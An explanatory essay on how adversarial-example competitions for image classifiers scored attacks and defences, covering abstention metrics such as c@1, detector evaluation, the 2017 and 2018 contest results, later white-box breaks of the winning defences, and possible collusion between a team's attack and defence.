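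Peñas and Rodrigo also compare c@1 with the rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for an error. That rule ranks systems as if each blank were worth half a correct answer, however good or bad the system is. They consider this arbitrary. In a 2009 question-answering contest, two systems had 237 and 236 correct answers out of 500, so both had an accuracy of 0.47. The first left 107 questions blank and made 156 errors, while the second answered everything and made 264 errors. Their c@1 scores were 0.58 and 0.47.

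In an attack competition, the trouble with c@1 is that its threshold for answering moves. If *a* is the share of all items that a classifier gets right and *u* the share it leaves unanswered, then c@1 equals *a*(1 + *u*). On a large test, answering one more item raises the score if:

*p* > *a* / (1 + *u*)

For the system with 60 correct answers and 20 unanswered, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. If an attack cuts the correct answers to 20 and the unanswered share stays the same, the threshold falls to 17%. The rule therefore encourages more guessing as an attack does more damage, although a safe system should guess less in that situation.

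Organisers could score an attack by how far it lowers a defence's c@1. The next table shows what happens to the same system if the attack changes the outcome on ten images.

| Effect on ten images | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Right answers become wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Right answers become refusals | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.65 |
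| Wrong answers become refusals | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0.78 |

Forcing a refusal earns the attacker more than half as much as causing an error. But an attack can backfire, as in the last row, if its changes make the classifier decline images it would otherwise have misclassified.

The first forced refusals gain an attack much less against a better classifier. If the classifier would otherwise get every image right, making it decline a share *u* of them lowers its score from 1 to (1 − *u*)(1 + *u*) = 1 − *u*². The score falls by 1 percentage point if it declines 10% of the images, 25 points if it declines half, and 100 points if it declines all of them.

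The result also depends on which images the organisers pool. Suppose a defence labels 100 unaltered images correctly and declines to answer on the altered version of each. Its c@1 is 0.75 over all 200 images, but zero over the altered images alone, the same as for a defence that labelled every altered image wrongly. A contest that used c@1 would have to state in advance whether it would pool all the images or score the altered ones alone.

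### Should detecting an attack earn credit?

Many researchers have built detectors that try to recognise adversarial examples and refuse them, believing this to be easier than labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of these detectors in 2017, and others have failed since, as Tramèr recounts in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for a change that fools both it and the classifier.

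Tramèr proves that detection can't be much easier than classification, at least if computing time is no object. He calls a detector robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every version within some distance, say 8. From any such detector he constructs a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to a distance of 4:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, return that label.
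2. If it refuses, search all the images within 4 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts.
3. Return the detector's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original, which is within 4 of the altered image. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original. The detector must reject or correctly label every image in that range, so its label for the accepted image is correct.

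The search would take far too long to run in practice, but Tramèr uses the proof to check whether published claims are plausible. One detector's reported results implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. If that were true, his construction would give a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. Unlimited computation may make robust classification much easier, but Tramèr knows of no method that exploits this, and he thinks it more likely that most of the detectors had faced weak attacks.

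A contest that gives full credit for detection should not rank detectors and ordinary classifiers together under the same distance limit, because the detectors have the easier task. Tramèr's result suggests that a detector tested at 8 is roughly comparable to a classifier tested at 4. The best defences with mathematical guarantees are consistent with this, since on CIFAR-10 a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a limit of 8 and a classifier had 39% at 4. Tramèr's proof doesn't apply to contests without a distance limit, such as bird-or-bicycle.

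Detectors should also be tested against adaptive attackers, because they can do well against generic examples just by recognising the patterns that common attack methods leave. Organisers who want to credit detection should let attackers query the detector or give them its code, as Brown and colleagues planned to do.

Letting a classifier decline to answer seems to help somewhat, even under strong attack. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that searches images very close to each input and declines if it finds one it would label differently. They designed attacks specifically against it. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8 and no penalty for refusing altered images, the attacks succeeded on 43% of images, compared with 50% against the best earlier method they tested.

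Such gains are hard to compare unless every entry declines about the same share of ordinary images. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves a trade-off between performance on ordinary inputs and robustness, however a classifier decides when to abstain. For their comparison, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues set every method they could adjust to decline 5% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images that it would have labelled correctly.

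### Forcing a classifier to decline

Most research on detectors counts refusing an altered image as a success for the defence, however slight the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object that refusing can cause serious problems. If a self-driving car's classifier declines to read a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, the car may be unable to react properly, and a person may have to step in.

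They found an extreme case in CCAT, an earlier method for training classifiers that can decline. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CCAT declined only 1.8% of the unaltered images. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, CCAT failed on 24.5% of the digits, counting mislabeled images and refusals of unaltered images but not refusals of altered ones. Four other earlier methods failed on every digit. But for 99.3% of the digits, attacks could make CCAT refuse by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, or about 5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When the researchers counted those refusals as failures too, CCAT's failure rate rose to 99.4%, almost as high as the other four methods' rates. Their own method's rate rose from 9.6% to 9.7%.

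Their general solution is to make the cost of a refusal depend on the size of the change. In one version, declining an image at distance *r* from the original costs:

refusal cost = (1 − *r* / limit)ᵗ

The penalty for a mislabelled image is 1. With a limit of 8 and *t* = 1, the penalty for declining an image is 0.75 after a change of 2 and 0.25 after a change of 6. The attack is scored by whichever result gives the defence the largest penalty. The penalty for declining falls as the change grows because a classifier should be able to cope with a barely altered image, while a heavily altered one may be too hard to label safely. However, the choice of penalty can change the ranking. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, the paper's method beat the best earlier one when only refusals of very small changes were penalised, but lost to it under this formula with *t* = 2, because the paper's method tended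 to decline heavily altered digits.

A fixed penalty would be easier to explain in a competition. If a defence gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one and scores 0 for declining, then an attack that turns a correct answer into a refusal does 1/(1 + λ) as much damage as one that turns it into an error. The organisers could credit attackers in the same proportion, so a refusal would count as half a hit for λ = 1 and a tenth of a hit for λ = 9. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 10% of images and makes it decline another 5%, while attack B fools it on 6% and makes it decline 60%. If refusals get no credit, A wins by 10 points to 6. With λ = 9, B wins by 12 points to 10.5.

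Attackers should earn credit for making a classifier decline to answer only if it labelled the image correctly before the attack and people can still recognise the image afterwards. Otherwise attackers could earn credit by submitting grey smears, which a good classifier ought to decline. Organisers also need to make sure that a classifier can't score higher by crashing than by declining.

As with crashes, the harm from a forced refusal depends on what the system does next. Organisers with no particular use in mind should at least publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for every pair of attack and classifier, along with the same shares for the unaltered images, so that readers can apply their own λ.

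## Whether high scores meant robust classifiers

A defence's score in the 2017 competition was a mean, like an attack's. Kurakin and colleagues averaged its accuracy over all the attacks, targeted and untargeted:

score(*d*) = (1 / (|*A*| × *N*)) × Σ [ *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) = *TrueLabel*ₖ ]

Here |*A*| is the number of attacks, and the sum runs over every attack *a* and every image *k*. The table also gives each defence's worst-case score, which is its lowest accuracy against any single attack.

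| Rank | Team | Mean score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL won easily, but one attack fooled its defence on almost nine images out of ten. Rafael Moraes, in 24th place, had the highest worst-case score of any entry.

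### Why the averages were so high

With 145 attacks in the final scoring, each determined only 0.7% of a defence's score. If TSAIL had labelled every image correctly against its worst opponent, its mean would have risen by 0.6 percentage points. Because TSAIL made 33,956 errors in total, at most seven attacks can have been as damaging as the worst one, and the other 138 or more must have done little harm.

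Many of the attacks were weak. More than half of the 156 submitted ranked below the organisers' best baseline in their track, and the best untargeted baseline was the one-step method from 2014. The classifiers' scores also counted targeted attacks, whose teams earned nothing for causing an error other than the chosen one.

A small test by the team erko shows how much the choice of attack matters. The team averaged the predictions of four public networks already trained against attacks, then attacked the group with images prepared on different sets of networks. Images prepared on one ordinary network fooled the group 12.5% of the time, those prepared on seven ordinary networks 29% of the time, and those prepared on the same four networks every time. A contest with 70 attacks of the first kind, 25 of the second and 5 of the third would give this defence a mean score of 79% and a worst-case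 score of zero.

Moraes's 53.6% is the best result in the competition on this measure, but it is hard to interpret because Kurakin and colleagues don't describe the entry. It may have been more robust than the others, or it may have been unlike the networks that attackers used as surrogates. An attacker who had studied the entry might have reduced its accuracy far below 53.6%.

### How the top two defences worked

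TSAIL's defence used a denoiser, a neural network that estimates the noise an attacker has added to an image and subtracts it before classification. The team trained the denoiser to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image match its response to the original. Their paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), reports that training it to match the original image pixel by pixel works poorly, because the small amount of noise that remains grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. Against pixel changes of up to 16 prepared on another network, matching internal responses raised the accuracy of the Inception V3 network from 41% to 72%, compared with 56% for pixel matching. The contest entry put a separate denoiser in front of each of four public networks and averaged their outputs.

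The denoisers suited the contest well. The team had trained them on 14 kinds of attack, most of which altered images in several steps to fool a group of networks, as many of the leading contestants' attacks did. The attackers had also prepared their images on networks without a denoiser.

The runner-up, iyswim, resized each image at random to between 310 and 330 pixels a side and placed it at a random position on a black square of 331 pixels. Attackers often tune their changes to the surrogate's exact pixel grid, so a slight shift or change of scale can spoil them. The program averaged the network's answers over 30 such versions of the image, flipping each one left to right with probability one half. These steps raised the network's score from 77.3% to 92.4%.

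### Tests by attackers who knew the defence

In early 2018, three papers tested the two methods using attacks that had full access to the defended network. The table gives each method's accuracy under an earlier, weaker attack and under the new one.

| Method | Tested by | Largest change per value | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | Uesato and colleagues | 2 | 75% | 0% |
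| Denoiser | Athalye and Carlini | 4 | not given | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Uesato and colleagues | 2 | 36% | about 1% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 8 | 32.8% | 0% |

Attacking the denoiser required no new technique, because it is itself a neural network. An attacker can treat the denoiser and the classifier as one longer network and calculate which way to shift each pixel. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this with the code and trained network that Liao and colleagues had released, and could also make the classifier give any label they chose on every image they tried. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used the same approach with an even smaller limit on pixel changes. The 75% in their row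 is the accuracy against adversarial images made by attacking the classifier without its denoiser.

Random resizing took slightly more work to break. The inventors had tested it with images prepared against 21 fixed combinations of size and position. Those images fooled the network for the 21 combinations but often failed for others. But the contest version has only about 3,800 combinations, and an attacker can draw new ones at each step to look for a change that works on average over all of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took this approach in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong answer ten times out of ten, and its accuracy still fell to zero. In the 2017 competition report, iyswim had claimed that attackers who knew about the randomisation could not completely break the defence in practice.

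None of these tests clearly used the full contest entries. Both tests of random resizing left out iyswim's adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images as well as ordinary ones. Uesato and colleagues deliberately tested each idea on its own, and Athalye and Carlini don't mention the four-network version of the denoiser. The full entries might have resisted the attacks slightly better. But one contest attack had already cut the accuracy of the network inside iyswim's defence to 1.9% when that network was used alone, so adversarial training of that kind probably wouldn't have been enough to protect the entry.

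Researchers disagree about how much these results matter. Liao and colleagues argue that attackers rarely have full access to a practical system, so resistance to black-box attacks is more desirable. They concede in a footnote that even their "white-box" tests assumed an attacker unaware of the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini reply that security against such an attacker "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even in a black-box setting, they say, the attacker may know which method the defender uses and lack only the exact parameters. Uesato and colleagues, however, count the denoiser as real progress against black-box attacks.

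TSAIL's 95.3% is good evidence of how the denoiser performs against attackers who have never heard of it, so the score's usefulness depends on how long the defence stays unfamiliar. If many websites adopted the denoiser, attackers would download the published version and use it as a surrogate, and the score would no longer be much use to the websites. Attackers adapted to known defences in a similar way within a year. In Brendel and colleagues' report, Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, whose attack came second in the 2018 targeted track, explain that they chose smoother patterns of change because the previous year's winning defences had tended to filter out fine noise.

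### The 2018 rules

The organisers of the 2018 contest had four rules that made it harder for a defence to win without being robust.

A classifier always had to give the same answer to the same image. Without this rule, a defence could have confused attackers by answering partly at random. Suppose a classifier gives the right label 60% of the time on images near the point where its answer changes. An attacker would need about 65 queries on one such image for the majority answer to be right 95% of the time, so the limit of 1,000 queries would be enough to test only 15 such images. In their proposal, Brendel and colleagues say that random noise inside a classifier easily disarms most attacks, though they don't link this to the rule.

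A program could get around the rule by calculating its "random" noise from the image itself, so that identical images always get identical noise but changing one pixel produces completely different noise. Organisers could look for this by making tiny random changes to an image and checking whether the classifier's answers vary erratically.

Classifiers also had to judge each image without using earlier ones, so they couldn't replay a stored label for the original. The organisers planned to check that classifiers followed this rule. The rule also meant the contest couldn't reward some legitimate defences, such as a real website blocking a user who had sent a thousand nearly identical pictures.

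The organisers say only that they isolated each pair of attack and classifier to prevent cheating. This would have stopped an attack from reading the classifier's files or passing its answers to another attack. It would also have stopped a classifier from asking an outside service or a person for the right label.

Teams had to publish their code to be eligible for the final scoring. Other people could then find hidden tricks in the code and test the defence with full access. Athalye and colleagues think that releasing code and a trained network is perhaps the most useful way to make a robustness claim testable. In 2017 both of the leading defence teams released their code anyway, and Athalye and Carlini thank Liao and colleagues for doing so.

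### Could a team's attack and defence recognise each other?

Neither contest's design prevented a team's attack from passing information to the same team's defence. An attack can mark its images by changing a few pixel values by 1, which is within every limit used in 2017. Ten such values could encode any of ImageNet's thousand labels. The team's defence could then read the label from the mark instead of recognising the object. With one attack in each track, this could have earned the defence up to 10,000 extra points in 2017, when only 2,087 separated third place from fourth. Alternatively, the defence could help the attack by giving a wrong answer whenever it detected the mark. Isolating the attack from the defence doesn't prevent either trick, because the image carries the message.

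Several teams had the opportunity to cheat, but neither competition report describes any case of it. In 2017, TSAIL won all three tracks, and Anil Thomas and Stanford & Suns each reached the top five with both an attack and a defence. In 2018, Petuum-CMU and JeromeR each finished in the top three of all three tracks.

The published scores give some evidence against the first trick. TSAIL's untargeted attack fooled each counted defence on at least 13.6% of the images. If TSAIL's own defence was one of them, it labelled at most 86.4% of the images correctly, well below its average of 95.3%. By the same reasoning, the Stanford & Suns defence got at most 72.8% right against its own team's untargeted attack, compared with 91.1% on average. A defence that read the labels from its team's marks would have done much better. The scores can't show whether teams used the trick with targeted attacks,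 because the worst-case scores for those attacks were all zero.

There is less evidence about the second trick. TSAIL's attack may have fooled TSAIL's defence on anywhere from 13.6% to 88.2% of the images. Even a rate near the top of that range wouldn't prove cheating. The defence was built partly on public adversarially trained networks, and the attack's surrogates were networks with the same designs and training. A team naturally uses the networks it knows for both purposes.

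The 2018 scoring made the second trick self-defeating. A defence's score depended on the smallest change that any of the top five attacks needed to fool it. A defence that misclassified images carrying its own team's mark would therefore have received a terrible score once the team's attack reached the top five, and would then have dropped out of the five defences used to score attacks.

Organisers can remove most of the incentive by ignoring a team's own attacks when they score its defence, and its own defence when they score its attacks. In 2017 this would have left at least 143 opponents for each defence. Two teams could still cooperate, so organisers should also publish the result for every pair of attack and defence, where an unusual score would stand out.

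### The 2018 winners

Petuum-CMU won the 2018 defence track with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Write *f*(*X*) for the network's output on an image *X* with the true label *Y*. Training looks for the network that minimises the average of:

loss(*f*(*X*), *Y*) + (1 / λ) × max over *X*′ within ε of *X* of loss(*f*(*X*), *f*(*X*′))

The first part penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalises the largest change in the network's output that the training program can find among images within a distance ε of the original. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness, but usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. The entry combined three networks trained this way.

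The second and third teams, Wilson and JeromeR, also relied on adversarial training. This was a change from 2017, when the top two defences owed much of their success to processing the image before passing it to a network.

Brendel and colleagues later tested the three winning defences and two baselines using four standard attacks with full access to the models. They report that the winners had made substantial progress under the contest's conditions, but that the improvement carried over to these white-box attacks only "to a small extent". They show the results in a graph without exact figures. The true gain may have been even smaller, because standard attacks can miss weaknesses that a specially designed one would find.

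The evidence for adversarial training in general is better. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose inventors claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't disprove either paper's claims. Uesato and colleagues tested one such network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8. A gradient-based attack left it with 47% accuracy. A second attack, which masking couldn't block because it didn't use gradients, fooled the network on only 0.2% of images where the first had failed. The network's robustness therefore seems to have been real, though it was still far from safe.

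### What a comparison of the two years can show

It is tempting to credit the 2018 scoring rule with producing better defences.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' access | None | 1,000 queries per image |
| Defence score | Average accuracy over all attacks | Median of the smallest change found by any of five attacks |
| Images | ImageNet's 1,000 categories | Smaller images, 200 categories |
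| Random answers | Allowed | Banned |
| Winning method | Denoisers | Adversarial training |
| White-box tests | Denoiser fell to 0% when researchers attacked it | Small improvement over baselines |

But too much else changed at the same time. Attackers' queries alone might have defeated the denoiser under any scoring formula. The ban on random answers ruled out the 2017 runner-up in its original form. Adversarial training is easier on small images, and Athalye and colleagues note that researchers had found it difficult at the scale of ImageNet. The three papers that broke the 2017 methods appeared months before the 2018 contest opened in July, so well-informed teams had good reason to avoid those methods under any scoring rule.

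The white-box tests also differed. Researchers attacked the 2017 methods at a fixed limit and measured accuracy, while the 2018 organisers tested complete entries and compared them with baselines. A network with 0% accuracy at a limit of 4 could still take larger changes to fool than a baseline.

Re-scoring the 2017 defences by worst case puts Moraes first, but teams had built their defences for a different rule, as they had with the attacks. To measure how a scoring rule affects what teams build, organisers would have to assign teams at random to two contests that differed only in that rule.

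### The worst result for each image

Researchers who test defences have settled on a stricter measure than either of the 2017 scores. Uesato and colleagues define adversarial risk as the average, over images, of the worst loss that any permitted change to each image could cause. Nobody can search all the permitted changes, so in practice researchers run several strong attacks and count an image as correct only if every attack fails on it:

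per-image score(*d*) = (1 / *N*) × Σₖ [ *d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) = *TrueLabel*ₖ for every attack *a* ]

Suppose three attacks each fool a defence on 30 of 100 images, and no two fool it on the same image. The defence's mean and worst-case scores are both 70%, but its per-image score is 10%, because an attacker who could try all three attacks would succeed on 90 images.

The 2017 organisers already had the labels needed to compute per-image scores. TSAIL's defence made an average of 6.8 errors per photograph over the 145 attacks, and Moraes's made 18.6. Both per-image scores could therefore have been zero, if at least one attack fooled each defence on every photograph. A per-image score never exceeds the worst-case score, so TSAIL's was at most 11.8% and Moraes's at most 53.6%.

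Adding a hundred weak attacks to a contest raises most defences' mean scores, but it can only lower this per-image score or leave it unchanged. Scores from contests with different numbers of attacks therefore aren't comparable. Random defences can also lose points by chance. A classifier that makes a random error on 1% of its answers would misclassify about 77% of the images at least once over 145 attacks, even if none of the attacks had any real effect. To deal with this, organisers can require repeatable answers, as in 2018, or count only errors that persist over several tries, as Athalye and colleagues did.

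AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, applies the per-image rule to defences in research papers, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank them. A fixed set gives every defence the same test, but Athalye and colleagues also want an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete. The 2017 contest couldn't include any because attacks and defences had the same deadline. In 2018 an attack could adapt to a classifier's answers while it ran, but only within 1,000 queries. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computation, such as a cap below several thousand steps, because a defence that merely takes longer to break is no more robust.

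A contest could add adaptive attacks with reasonable effort. The organisers could score all the defences as usual, publish the code of the best ten and give attackers another month to break them. The final ranking would depend on the defences' per-image scores over both rounds. Teams could still win the first round with an unfamiliar method, but they would also have to do well in the second to win the contest.
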